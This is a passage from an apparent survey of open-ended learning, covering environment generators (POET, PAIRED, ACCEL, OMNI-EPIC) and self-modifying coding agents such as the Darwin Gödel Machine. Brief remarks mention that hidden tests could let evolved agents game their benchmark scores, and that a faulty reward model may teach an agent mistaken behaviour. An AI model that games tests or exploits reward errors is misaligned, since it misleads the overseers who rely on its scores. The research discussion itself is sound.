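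The computing budgets are also open to dispute. In the 2019 experiments, the curriculum received as much training as POET had spent on the target course and its ancestors. This budget excludes the many other courses POET was working on at the same time, though nobody could have known in advance which of them would matter. A full run with 20 pairs and 25,200 iterations can involve about 500,000 training steps, but counting all of them toward one target would be unfair to POET, since the same run solves many courses.

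Both curricula were also simple. They moved in a straight line from flat ground to the target and could not introduce a different obstacle on the way or return to an earlier one. Wang and colleagues cite several automatic methods for building curricula but did not test POET against them. Agents trained with a better curriculum might have solved more of the targets.

The experiment without transfer avoids most of these problems, because both versions of POET invented their own courses and the same fixed criteria determined how difficult those courses were. Nasir and colleagues provide some independent support. They tried one version without transfer and another that transferred walkers at random, and stopped the runs of both early because the results were so poor. This suggests that transfer helps because POET tests which walker suits which course.

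### POET in a simple game

Walking is a convenient test for POET because every metre earns a reward. In *Transfer Dynamics in Emergent Evolutionary Curricula* (2022), Dharna, Hoover and colleagues studied PINSKY, a version of POET for a two-dimensional game where an agent must take a key to a door while monsters chase it. Scores are less informative in this game, so PINSKY instead rejects a level as too easy if an agent making random moves can win it, and as too hard if a planning program cannot.

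PINSKY's success depended heavily on the reward. The game's usual scoring gives a point for each monster killed, and agents trained on it learned to hunt monsters instead of going to the door. They solved 62% of the levels with one door, and 8% and 13% in two runs of a version with several doors. When the reward depended on reaching the goal quickly and staying alive, agents solved 83% and 90% of the single-door levels and 29% of the levels with several doors. A system that generates environments therefore still needs a reward that matches what people want.

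Dharna and colleagues then sorted the levels into kinds, based on features such as the number of monsters and the distance to the key. Most transfers were between levels of the same kind, but between 39% and 75% of the solved levels, depending on the experiment, had involved a transfer from a level of a different kind. They conclude that these rarer transfers were crucial. The percentages alone don't prove this, because some of those levels might have been solvable without the transferred agent.

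They also removed the filter in two runs, one with single-door levels and one with multi-door levels. Most levels were then of one kind, and the share that agents solved fell to 61% in the first run and 10% in the second. Impossible levels, which the filter would have rejected, may explain some of that drop. The loss of variety is harder to explain that way, which suggests that a minimal criterion does more than save computation.

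### Specialists in a finite world

Neither POET nor PINSKY produced an agent that could solve every problem its system had invented. In one run of Enhanced POET, Wang and colleagues tested the walkers from the first 80 solved courses on all 80. Walkers did badly on courses created much later than their own, and had only limited success on earlier ones. The skills were spread across the population, and a walker that learned to handle one course could lose the ability to handle another.

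This is an important gap if the goal is general AI. POET trains each walker on one course at a time and never rewards it for remembering the others. Wang and colleagues suggested in 2019 that a compound environment could score an agent on several courses at once. Larger or growing networks may also help. In experiments by Nasir and colleagues, agents from late in a run coped better with unfamiliar courses than early ones did. The best version with growing networks solved 90% of 60 courses made by other versions, which is much closer to a general walker, though its skills were still limited to walking.

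The world also limits POET. In the original version, gaps and stumps have maximum sizes. Enhanced POET can generate landscapes of any complexity, but the walker's body stays the same, so no amount of training will let it cross a gap wider than it can jump. Wang and colleagues expect that Enhanced POET would eventually run out of new landscapes the walker can physically cross, and the ANNECS count would then stop rising. They argue that the algorithm could continue in a richer world, but that world would have to offer more to learn than how to get from left to right.

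## Generating environments worth learning from

POET's limits of 50 and 300 suited only its own reward formula, so other kinds of environments need a more general rule for what is worth learning. In 2019 Clune called the reward for an environment generator a wide-open question. A generator also needs a richer space to search than POET's, because an agent can't learn skills such as arithmetic from obstacle courses of stumps and gaps.

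### Rewarding difficulty

Rewarding the generator whenever the agent does badly is an obvious rule, but it can lead to environments that are impossible to solve. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) tested the rule on mazes in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*. A generator placed an agent, a goal and then blocks on a grid, and the agent had to find the goal while seeing only a small area around it. The generator learned to wall off the goal because that was the surest way to make the agent fail, but an agent can't learn to navigate from a maze with no solution.

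The same thing happened with a simulated hopping robot, where the generator pushed on the robot's joints. At first the researchers limited the size of the pushes. After they lifted the limit, the robot's reward fell to zero and stayed there for the rest of training.

Domain randomization, which chooses every setting at random, avoids this trap. But randomly scattered blocks rarely form corridors, and random mazes don't get harder as the agent improves.

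### Regret and PAIRED

Dennis and colleagues rewarded the generator for regret instead. Regret is the gap between the best score achievable in an environment $e$ and the score that the agent's policy $\pi$ gets there:

$$\text{Regret}(\pi, e) = \max_{\pi'} V_{\pi'}(e) - V_{\pi}(e)$$

A maze with no solution has zero regret, since even a perfect agent would score nothing. A maze the agent has mastered also has zero regret.

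Computing regret exactly requires the best policy for each maze, which nobody has. PAIRED (Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design) estimates it by training two agents. The protagonist is the agent the researchers want to use, and the antagonist provides a comparison. The estimate is the antagonist's score minus the protagonist's, as in these invented cases:

| Maze | Antagonist | Protagonist | Estimated regret |
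|---|---|---|---|
| Both agents solve it | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Only the antagonist does well | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| The goal is walled off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Training pushes the generator and the antagonist to increase this difference and the protagonist to reduce it. The antagonist and the protagonist each attempt a maze several times, and the program subtracts the protagonist's average score from the antagonist's best score, which makes the estimate of the difference less noisy.

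Among mazes that the protagonist fails, regret is highest in the easiest ones. Suppose an agent that reaches the goal in $T$ steps gets a reward of $1 - T/250$. If the antagonist needs 50 steps in a short maze and 200 in a long one, its rewards are 0.8 and 0.2. If the protagonist gets no reward in either, regret is four times as high in the short maze, which pushes the generator towards short mazes until the protagonist can solve them. The mazes then get harder without a hand-written schedule.

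Dennis and colleagues proved that if training reaches an equilibrium, where neither the protagonist nor the other two networks together can gain by changing, the protagonist's policy has the smallest possible worst-case regret:

$$\pi^* \in \arg\min_{\pi}\, \max_{e}\, \text{Regret}(\pi, e)$$

This policy succeeds wherever success is possible, provided that some policy can do so and that success and failure earn clearly different rewards. But networks that train against each other may never reach an equilibrium.

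The researchers tested their agents on mazes designed by people. PAIRED's agents solved two mazes, called Labyrinth and Maze, in 40% and 18% of trials. Agents trained by the difficulty-seeking generator solved them in 10% and 0% of trials, and agents trained on random mazes solved neither.

A later comparison did not reproduce PAIRED's advantage over random mazes. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) tested several methods on 12 mazes. Agents trained on random mazes succeeded 62% of the time on average, and PAIRED's agents 39%. The random generator in this comparison placed 0 to 60 blocks, so it produced both easy and hard mazes. Parker-Holder and colleagues think PAIRED did poorly because its generator is hard to train. The generator places dozens of blocks before it gets any reward, and the reward barely indicates which blocks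 helped.

### ACCEL: editing instead of designing

The generator doesn't have to be a trained network. Prioritized Level Replay (PLR) creates environments at random, which researchers call levels, and stores the ones with the highest estimated regret for training. ACCEL, the method of Parker-Holder and colleagues, adds evolution to this:

1. It generates simple levels, such as empty rooms, and stores those with high estimated regret.
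2. It trains the agent on a stored level.
3. It makes a few random edits to that level, such as adding or removing a block.
4. It tests the agent on the edited level without training there, and stores the level if its estimated regret is high enough. It then returns to step 2.

The method relies on similar levels having similar regret, so that a small change to a useful level often produces another useful one.

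ACCEL trains only one agent, so it can't estimate regret by comparing two. It uses the agent's own predictions instead. Many reinforcement learning agents include a network that predicts, at each step, how much reward is still to come. ACCEL's estimate, the positive value loss, is

$$\text{average of } \max(A_t, 0) \text{ over all steps } t, \qquad A_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

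with $\delta_t = r_t + \gamma \hat{V}(s_{t+1}) - \hat{V}(s_t)$.

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\hat{V}$ is the predicted future reward, so $\delta_t$ measures how much better the step turned out than predicted. $A_t$ sums these differences from step $t$ to the end of the attempt, with $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ reducing the weight of later ones. A high value means the agent often did better than it predicted, which suggests that it can sometimes get a good result but not yet reliably.

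On the 12 test mazes, ACCEL's agents had an average success rate of 90%, compared with 71% for PLR's. On much larger mazes, 51 squares on each side instead of 15, the rates were 53% and 25%. Much of the gain came from editing. In a shorter experiment on 11 mazes, replacing the edits with new random levels reduced the success rate from 79% to 58%. A network trained to choose the edits did slightly worse than random editing, at 74%.

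Parker-Holder and colleagues also tried ACCEL on POET's walker. During training, a growing share of the stored courses met all three of POET's criteria for an extremely challenging course. Unlike POET, ACCEL had no novelty bonus or fixed limits on the score, and it trained a single walker for all its courses instead of a specialist for each.

That walker succeeded only 12% of the time on new extremely challenging courses, compared with 1% for PLR. The researchers then used the published settings to rebuild six of the hardest courses that POET had solved. The average success rate was 12% on one course and 3% or less on the other five, although nine of the ten training runs produced a walker that solved at least one course at least once in 100 tries. This test was harder than POET's because POET's walkers had practised on one fixed version of each course, while ACCEL's faced a new random version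 every time.

ACCEL also used much less computation than POET. It needed about 2 billion simulated movements, which the paper reports as less than 0.05% of POET's total in one place and less than 0.5% in another. The higher figure fits a full POET run, which involves about 500,000 training steps, each with 512 attempts of up to 2,000 movements. ACCEL can generate courses as hard as POET's, but POET's specialists are still better at crossing the particular courses they trained on.

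### Scoring what an agent can still learn

A regret estimate is useful only if it identifies levels the agent can still learn from. In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) checked this in a simulation where a robot uses distance readings to steer around obstacles. They collected 2,500 levels, spread evenly from those a trained agent never solved to those it always solved, and calculated two common estimates of regret for each.

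One estimate compares the agent's predictions with its best past result on the level. This estimate rose slightly with the success rate but was unrelated to how much the agent could still learn. The positive value loss did a little better, but it was so noisy that mastered levels often ranked alongside useful ones. As a result, much of the agents' training was on levels they could already solve. Rutherford and colleagues suspect the cause is poor predictions by the agent, since a robot that senses only nearby obstacles can't predict well how an attempt will end.

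Their alternative uses only the success rate $p$, the fraction of attempts in which the agent solves the level:

$$\text{Learnability} = p(1-p)$$

The first factor is how often the agent has a success to learn from, and the second is how much room it has to improve. The table compares learnability with true regret, assuming that success earns 1, failure earns 0 and a perfect agent solves every solvable level.

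| Level | Success rate | True regret | Learnability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Solvable, but never solved so far | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Solved half the time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Nearly mastered | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| Mastered | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A level that the agent solves half the time has almost three times the learnability score of one that it solves nine times out of ten. Learnability and regret differ most on solvable levels that the agent has never solved. These levels rank first by regret, but their learnability is zero because the agent never succeeds on them.

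Rutherford and colleagues built a simple method around this score. It tries the agent on thousands of random levels, keeps those with the highest learnability, and trains the agent on a mixture of these and new random levels. They compared it with PLR, ACCEL and purely random levels by testing each method's agents on 10,000 random solvable levels and examining the levels where those agents did worst. With a single robot, all the methods had similar averages over the full set, but the new method was clearly better on the worst levels. It was also better on the worst mazes, although most methods did about equally well on mazes designed by people.

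The researchers also trained agents using true regret, which they could calculate by allowing only solvable levels. Those agents did about as well as the ones trained on learnability. This suggests that regret is a sound goal and that the usual estimates of it are poor.

The criticism applies less directly to ACCEL's results with the walker. Rutherford and colleagues ran ACCEL with the estimate based on past best results, while its inventors used the positive value loss. The walker also earns reward for every metre, which probably makes its future reward easier to predict than a robot's chance of reaching a distant goal.

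The learnability formula requires a clear success or failure and an environment without chance events. If success depended on a coin toss, $p$ would stay at 0.5 and the level would keep the highest possible score, even though the agent had nothing to learn there. For tasks without a clear success or failure, Rutherford and colleagues suggest measuring how much the reward varies between attempts, but a coin toss would inflate that measure too. Their method also has to test the agent on thousands of levels before each round of training, which is practical only in a fast simulator.

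### One agent for a vast space of tasks

POET ended with a population of specialists, and ACCEL's single walker had only a few kinds of obstacle to learn. DeepMind's XLand project (2021) tested whether one agent could handle a much wider range of tasks. XLand is a simulated 3D world in which a program generates the terrain, objects and goals. A goal combines simple conditions, such as holding one object while standing near another, and some tasks involve other players who have their own goals. The training process favoured tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard for the current agent, and Parker-Holder and colleagues describe this process as similar to PLR.

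The final agents had each practised on hundreds of thousands of different games. They earned at least some reward on every test task that a person could solve, including versions of hide and seek and capture the flag they had not trained on.

In 2023 DeepMind followed this with AdA (Adaptive Agent), trained in a larger version of the same world. AdA learns within a task through its network's memory, as RL² does. Given an unfamiliar task and a few attempts, it explored, remembered what worked and improved about as quickly as human players. It performed better with a larger network, a longer memory and a richer set of training tasks. AdA combines Clune's second and third pillars, because the outer loop produced both a way of learning and the order of the tasks.

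XLand and AdA are good evidence that training on a vast range of tasks can produce a generalist. But the tasks all share one kind of physics and one short, human-written list of possible conditions.

### Which learnable tasks are interesting

In a larger space, a generator can find endless tasks that are learnable but pointless. One common rule rewards learning progress, meaning how fast the agent's score is improving. Suppose a household robot has learned to put two plates on a table. It can still make progress on putting out three plates, or four, or blue ones, or on placing them five centimetres to the left. A generator that rewards progress could therefore produce nothing but plate tasks. Regret and learnability have the same weakness, because neither measures whether a skill is worth learning.

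As a partial remedy, Clune proposed in 2019 to reward the generator for an environment if agents could make progress in it and if agents from earlier environments learned it faster than agents starting from scratch. The second condition rules out puzzles that have nothing in common with other environments. It wouldn't rule out the plate-placing tasks, since a robot that can place three plates will learn to place four very quickly.

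*OMNI* (2023) instead uses a foundation model to judge which tasks are interesting. It starts from the idea that people can recognize interesting problems but have never managed to define what makes them interesting, and that a model trained on huge amounts of human writing may have absorbed this sense. The system gives the model a list of tasks the agent can already do, and the model picks others that would be interesting next. The system combines these picks with a measure of learning progress to select tasks that are both learnable and interesting. In its experiments, agents trained this way did better than agents trained on random tasks or on tasks chosen for learning progress alone.

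A judge of this kind may only reproduce human taste. It has learned what people found interesting enough to write about, so it could reject a useful task that resembles nothing in that writing. This is a serious restriction if the aim is to discover kinds of intelligence that people would not have thought of.

Human taste has guided searches well before, though. Visitors to Picbreeder bred images by choosing pictures they liked. When researchers later set those images as goals, the site's algorithm could not effectively breed them again. Clune also wanted a way to keep generated environments relevant to human problems, and a judge with human taste provides one.

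### Darwin-complete encodings

Even a perfect judge can choose only among environments the generator can express. POET's obstacle settings can't describe a door, a swimming pool or a game of chess. Clune calls a way of encoding environments Darwin-complete if it can express any possible learning environment. The name follows "Turing-complete", the term for a system that can carry out any computation a computer can. Researchers have tried to reach or approach Darwin-completeness in at least three ways: neural networks that output training data, programs written by language models, and learned simulators.

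*Generative Teaching Networks* (2019), by a team at Uber that included Stanley and Clune, uses one neural network to generate training examples for a new learner network. The program then tests the trained learner on a real task and traces the error back through the learner's whole training to calculate how each weight in the generator should change. A recurrent generator is Turing-complete, so in theory it could produce anything from labelled pictures to a virtual world with sound and touch.

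The experiments were much more modest and covered only learning from labelled examples. In one, the generator made images to teach a learner to recognise handwritten digits. According to Clune, the images looked alien and no person could have recognised them as digits. The learner still learned to recognise real digits, four times faster than it did from real examples. That figure doesn't count the training of the generator, which requires training many learners. The team also used generated data to speed up architecture search.

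A judge with human taste would probably have thrown these images away. They are a small example of useful training material that looks unlike anything people would make.

### Environments written as code

*OMNI* chose from tasks that people had supplied. *OMNI-EPIC* (2024) extends it by having a language model write the code for each environment, including both the simulated world and its reward.

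The system keeps an archive of earlier tasks. To create a new task, it gives the language model a few related tasks from the archive and asks for one that builds on them. The model describes the new task in words and then writes the program for it. The system then retrieves the most similar tasks in the archive and asks a model whether the new one is interestingly different, for example because it is surprising or worthwhile. If the new task passes, an agent trains on it.

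*OMNI-EPIC* gives two reasons for judging a task again after generating it. The model can't read the whole archive at once, so it may propose a task the archive already contains. Models are also often better at evaluating an idea than at producing a good one. The paper compares the process to scientific research, where someone has an idea after reading a few papers and then searches the literature to see whether it is new.

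This check compares new tasks only with the archive. A task can be new to the archive and still closely resemble an environment in the language model's training data, so a long list of varied tasks doesn't prove that the system invented anything new. *OMNI-EPIC* is also not yet Darwin-complete. A programming language can express any computation, but the experiments used a single physics simulator and tasks for simulated robots.

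### Learned worlds and SIMA 2

A world model is a network that predicts what will happen next in a world, given what has happened so far and what the agent does. Google DeepMind's Genie 3 is a world model that turns a written description or a starting image into a realistic scene that people and agents can explore. It updates the picture in real time as the user presses keys or moves the mouse, and nobody has to program the objects or the physics.

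*SIMA 2*, a Google DeepMind report published in December 2025, put an agent into such worlds. The agent is a version of the company's Gemini model trained further on video games. It sees the screen and uses a keyboard and mouse, with no access to the game's internal data. In its self-improvement process, one Gemini model proposes a task, the agent attempts it, another model scores the attempt, and the agent trains on its own experience. In the report's experiments, the agent learned new skills this way in games it had not seen before, and the process also worked in worlds generated by Genie 3.

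This combination automates the world, the task and the reward, which are most of what people normally supply to a reinforcement learning agent. The agent starts with Gemini's general knowledge, and most of its game training consists of recordings of people playing, so the report's description of the new skills as learned "from scratch" is true only in a narrow sense.

The evidence is also stronger for games than for generated worlds. The team measured how well the agent copes with unfamiliar environments using a Viking survival game and 50 Minecraft tasks, but assessed its abilities in Genie 3 qualitatively. Scoring is harder in a generated world because it has no reliable internal record of events, such as whether the agent has picked up an object. If the model that scores the attempts rewards one by mistake, the agent may learn to repeat the behavior that was rewarded.

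### Coding agents that build worlds

Other recent systems have a language model build an environment inside a conventional game engine, where a program can check the result. *SimWorld Studio* (2026) describes a coding agent, SimCoder, that builds 3D streets, parks and mazes from written instructions or pictures. One checker measures physical faults, such as objects that overlap or float. Another uses a vision model to compare screenshots of the scene with the instructions. SimCoder revises the scene in response, and when the same fault recurs, it writes a tool or a set of instructions that it can reuse.

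The quality of the scenes depended on the language model, the tools and the checks. When building from written instructions, SimCoder scored 0.77 out of 1 with Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.36 with a small model, Qwen3.5-9B. On a set of nine test scenes, a coding agent without the special tools scored 0.16. Adding the tools raised this to 0.45, and adding the checks raised it by another 0.10.

SimCoder also sets navigation tasks in its scenes. It reads the engine's map of walkable ground and chooses a start and a goal with a path between them, so every task has a solution. PAIRED needed a second agent to avoid impossible tasks, but SimCoder needs only an ordinary calculation because navigation, unlike many other tasks, has a simple test of whether a task is possible.

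In the final experiment, SimCoder received the navigating agent's results after each round and adjusted the difficulty of the next scenes. Agents trained this way had a success rate 40 percentage points higher than an untrained agent and 18 points higher than one trained in fixed environments. Neither model's weights changed. The navigating agent improved by writing down rules for itself, and SimCoder improved by reading the agent's results.

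*Towards Adaptive Environment Generation for Training Embodied Agents* (Yeo, Weerakoon et al., 2026) uses more detailed feedback than a success rate. A language model looks at a map of the route a robot took through a simulated home and notes problems, such as passing too close to furniture. A second model moves or turns objects one at a time, for example to make a passage narrower. The results are preliminary. The changed rooms looked more realistic than rooms with randomly moved furniture, but the team had not yet trained an agent in them. The language model also sometimes misjudged the effect of moving an object, so the researchers had it look at the changed room and correct itself.

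Language models that use software also need practice environments, such as websites, code projects and collections of tools. The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) divides the automatic methods for making them into symbolic synthesis, which produces code or explicit rules, and neural synthesis, which uses a world model. It finds that researchers have good methods for checking whether an environment works correctly, but have done much less to measure whether a collection is varied, complex or realistic enough. An open-ended generator is supposed to provide these qualities.

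### More expressive spaces are harder to search

An encoding that can express every useful environment can also express far more useless ones. In 2019 Clune warned that Generative Teaching Networks might be too expressive to search in practice. He suggested restricting them to worlds with realistic physics, which would shrink the search space and make the skills learned there more relevant to people.

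The difficulty appears even in small spaces. Parker-Holder and colleagues tested ALP-GMM, an earlier method that samples more levels from areas where an agent is making progress. Its inventors had used it to vary two settings of the walker's courses. With eight settings, its walkers scored less than half as much as ACCEL's. The learnability method of Rutherford and colleagues starts from random levels, and they expect this to fail in a vast space where random generation almost never produces a valid environment.

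Making environments easier to search usually involves a tradeoff. Yeo and colleagues chose a simulator that builds homes from lists of objects because a program can move each object precisely, even though its images are less realistic. Worlds like Genie's look more realistic, but a written prompt doesn't precisely control their contents.

Language models make large spaces easier to search because they rarely propose a meaningless program. A random string of code almost never runs, but a model can write a playable obstacle course on the first attempt because it has learned from programs and games that people have made. The encoding in *OMNI-EPIC* could in principle be extended to almost any world, but the search starts from worlds like those people have already described, and nobody has yet measured how far from them it can go.

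## Agents that rewrite their own code

A language model that can write the code for an environment can also write the code for an agent, including its own. The idea of a program that rewrites itself is much older than language models. In one early design, the program could change its code only after proving that the change was useful.

### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a machine that starts with two pieces of human-written software. One interacts with the outside world and could be an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. The other, the proof searcher, looks for a new program together with a proof that switching to it now would lead to a higher score than keeping the current code. The score is usually the expected total reward over the rest of the machine's lifetime. If the searcher finds such a proof, the machine switches. The new program may replace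 any part of the machine's software, including the proof searcher.

The machine's proofs start from axioms, which are statements assumed to be true. The axioms describe the machine's hardware, initial code, rewards and whatever people know about its environment.

Schmidhuber proved that this strategy does not get stuck at a local optimum. Keeping the current code includes the option of searching for a better rewrite, so a proof that switching now is better already takes later rewrites into account.

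The guarantee covers only improvements that the machine can prove. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so even a machine with unlimited time would have to ignore some useful changes. A real machine would also miss changes whose proofs were too long for its time and memory. Schmidhuber thinks these limits should not worry us, because people cannot do much with an unprovable improvement either, but engineers constantly adopt improvements they have tested but not proved.

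Even simple changes to an agent built on a language model can't be proven to improve it. To prove that a new search tool would help a coding agent, an engineer would have to derive how a network with billions of weights will use the tool on programming tasks that nobody has set yet. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, note that a tool that helps in one setup may hinder the agent in another. Their system tests each change instead of requiring a proof.

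Ren and colleagues describe EURISKO, a program from the early 1980s that modified its own problem-solving rules and tested them. It relied heavily on its user to interpret the results and remove bad rules by hand. Automatically scored benchmarks have since replaced much of that work.

### A fixed agent that designs other agents

In *Automated Design of Agentic Systems*, Hu, Lu and Clune (2024) used tests to search for new agents. They varied the scaffold, which is the code, prompts and tools around a foundation model. A meta agent, whose task was to create or modify agents, wrote each new scaffold.

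Meta Agent Search starts with an archive of hand-designed agents. A meta agent reads the archive, describes a new idea and writes it as a Python function that takes a task and returns an answer. It checks twice that the design is new. The program then tests the agent, gives the meta agent up to five chances to fix errors, and adds the agent and its score to the archive.

In the main experiments, the meta agent ran on GPT-4 and designed agents for 30 rounds. Those agents ran on the cheaper GPT-3.5. The table gives their scores out of 100 on questions that the search had not used.

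| Test | Best of seven hand-designed agents | Search over prompts only | Meta Agent Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 65.8 | 69.1 | 79.4 |
| Mathematics | 39.0 | 30.6 | 53.4 |
| Questions from many subjects | 65.9 | 67.6 | 69.6 |
| Graduate-level science | 31.6 | 32.9 | 34.6 |

The gains in reading and mathematics are large, but those in the other two rows are within the margin of error of about three points. Hu and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 lacked the knowledge to answer many of the questions in those two rows, and that no scaffold could supply it.

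The agents designed for mathematics also did well on a different set of mathematics problems. The best of them scored 69.5%, compared with 43.6% for the best hand-designed agent. On the questions from many subjects, the agents designed for mathematics scored between 62.4% and 67.0%, about the same as the hand-designed agents.

In a separate experiment with visual puzzles, the best agent combined three earlier ideas for giving feedback on draft answers. These stepping stones had appeared in rounds 5, 11 and 12 and did not score well at first.

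The meta agent's own code never changed. By round 30 it had a longer archive to read, but given the same archive, it would have designed agents no better than in round 1. Hu and colleagues noted that the same method could improve the meta agent, since it is also an agent, but they left this for later work.

### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the same agent solves programming tasks and edits its own scaffold. An earlier system, Gödel Agent, was the first of this kind according to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), which also describes SICA, the Self-Improving Coding Agent, in which the best agent so far makes the next change. The Darwin Gödel Machine adds an archive from which any working agent can become a parent.

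The first agent was deliberately simple. It consisted of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a tool for running commands and a tool for editing files, which could only replace a whole file at a time. Each round then has five steps:

1. The program chooses a parent from the archive, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the log of a task it failed. It proposes one general improvement and writes it up like a feature request to a programmer.
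3. The parent carries out the request by editing a copy of its own code. The edited copy is its child.
4. The program tests the child on 10 programming tasks. If the child can still edit code, it gets 50 more tasks. On the SWE-bench benchmark, a child that solves over 40% of these 60 tasks and ranks among the top two in the archive gets another 140.
5. The program archives every child that can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

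The model in step 2 also receives the hidden tests for the failed task. This could help an agent game its score, but Zhang and colleagues found no hard-coded answers when they inspected the logs and code changes.

The chance of becoming a parent depends on two numbers. If agent $i$ solves a fraction $\alpha_i$ of its tasks and has $n_i$ children that can edit code, its weight is

$$w_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha_i-0.5)}} \times \frac{1}{1+n_i}$$

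The first factor rises steeply for scores around 50%, and the second shrinks as the agent has more working children. Dividing an agent's weight by the sum of all the weights gives its chance of selection. Here is an invented archive of three agents:

| Agent | Score | Working children | First factor | Second factor | Weight | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 4 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 24% |
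| B | 40% | 0 | 0.27 | 1 | 0.27 | 65% |
| C | 20% | 0 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 | 11% |

Agent A has the best score but has already produced four working children, so the program is more likely to try Agent B. If Agent A had no children, its chance of being chosen would be 61%. Even Agent C has some chance, in case it eventually leads to a better agent.

### What the runs achieved

Zhang and colleagues ran the system for 80 iterations on each of two benchmarks, SWE-bench and Polyglot. In SWE-bench, an agent gets a real software project and a description of a problem to fix, and hidden tests check the result. The researchers used tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 that people had checked were solvable. Polyglot has smaller tasks in several programming languages. The agents used OpenAI's o3-mini to work on the Polyglot tasks.

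On SWE-bench, the first agent solved 20.0% of the tasks and the best evolved agent solved 50.0%. On the full Polyglot benchmark, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents gained a tool for viewing and editing parts of a file, and they began making several attempts at a task and having a model choose the best one. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their own parents, so a search that kept only improvements would have discarded them.

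Zhang and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time to find out which ones mattered. The Polyglot scores in this table come from a subset of tasks, so they differ from the full-benchmark scores.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot subset |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The first agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive: always edit the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
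| Always edit the best agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |

Without the archive, the search made almost no progress, because one bad edit made all the later ones harder. Self-modification mattered less, since a version in which the first agent made every edit still gained 19 points on SWE-bench, compared with 30 for the full method.

Every version in the comparison ran for the same number of iterations, but their budgets differed. A full SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, while a run without self-modification or without the archive cost about $10,000. Some of the performance gap might disappear if the cheaper versions ran for longer, although Zhang and colleagues report that those versions' progress had slowed or stalled. Three full runs on Polyglot gave similar results, averaging 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, but the researchers report no repeat runs for SWE-bench.

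The improved scaffold also worked with some other models. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 19.0% of 200 SWE-bench tasks with the first agent's scaffold and 59.5% with the best evolved one. With o3-mini, the score rose from 23.0% to 33.0%. The scaffold evolved on Polyglot transferred less well, raising Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 32.0% to 33.3% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 35.6% to 36.8%, so its benefits may have been largely specific to o3-mini.

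The newer Claude model scored no higher than the older one in the first scaffold, which suggests that the scaffold limited both. Much of the gain on SWE-bench may therefore have come from repairing a deliberately poor starting point. The final agent performed about as well as the best human-designed open-source agent, but worse than the best closed ones.

### The decline of SWE-bench Verified

These scores are now mainly of historical interest. A later paper in the same line of work, discussed below, lists a human-designed agent that solved 71.8% of SWE-bench Verified with GPT-5.

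The benchmark has also lost much of its value. Zhang and colleagues already thought that its tasks were probably in foundation models' training data. In February 2026 OpenAI said the benchmark was no longer useful, according to Epoch AI's "SWE-bench Verified" (September 2026). Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

Memorised answers can't easily explain the whole rise from 20.0% to 50.0%, because the first and last agents used the same model. However, a better scaffold might help a model use a solution it has partly memorised. Faulty tests also affect the search itself, since it favours agents whose answers happen to pass them. The transfer from SWE-bench to Polyglot is better evidence of a general improvement. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the first agent's score. The agent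 evolved on Polyglot scored only 24.5% on SWE-bench, compared with the first agent's 20.0%.

### What the agents could not change

The Darwin Gödel Machine changed only scaffolds, not the weights of the foundation models, so the agents did not become more intelligent in the way a newly trained model might. Ren and colleagues describe scaffold changes as faster and easier to reverse, and weight changes as a slower but more stable way to consolidate what a system has learned. In principle, an agent that can edit any Python code could write a program to train its successor model, but Zhang and colleagues left this for later because of the computation it would need.

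The agents also could not change the archive, the benchmark, the rule for choosing parents or the instructions for reading failure logs. In the terms used earlier for recursive self-improvement, the only part of the procedure $G$ that improved was an agent's skill at carrying out a proposed edit.

The method assumes that as an agent gets better at programming tasks, it also gets better at improving itself. This is plausible because editing a scaffold is a programming task, and some evidence supports it. In the full method, 51.3% of new agents could still edit code, compared with 32.5% when the first agent made every edit.

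But deciding what to change is a different skill from making the change. A programmer who fixes bugs quickly may have poor judgment about which tools a team needs. The Darwin Gödel Machine mostly avoided this problem by having o1 propose the changes, so the agents never had to learn to choose improvements themselves.

### Judging an agent by its descendants

A benchmark score may also be a poor guide to which agent will have the best descendants. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) analyzed several finished searches, comparing the score each search had used to judge an agent with the best score among that agent's descendants. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two always rose together, and 0 that they were unrelated. The correlation was 0.29 on SWE-bench and 0.38 on Polyglot for the Darwin Gödel Machine, and 0.44 and 0.27 for SICA.

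Part of this mismatch comes from the measure itself. Every later agent descends from the first one, so the first agent counts as having the best descendants even though its own score is usually low. The figures therefore overstate how badly scores predict the results of future edits, but they still show that a low-scoring agent can be worth keeping.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine judges an agent by its clade, which is the agent together with all its descendants. The estimate is the share of tests that the whole clade has passed:

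$$\text{estimate} = \frac{\text{tests passed in the clade}}{\text{tests taken in the clade}}$$

Suppose agent P passed 20 of 60 tests and its two children passed 36 and 40. Agent Q passed 30 of 60, and its two children passed 24 and 27. Q itself scored higher than P, but P's clade passed 96 of 180 tests, or 53%, while Q's passed 81 of 180, or 45%. The new method is therefore more likely to choose P as the next parent.

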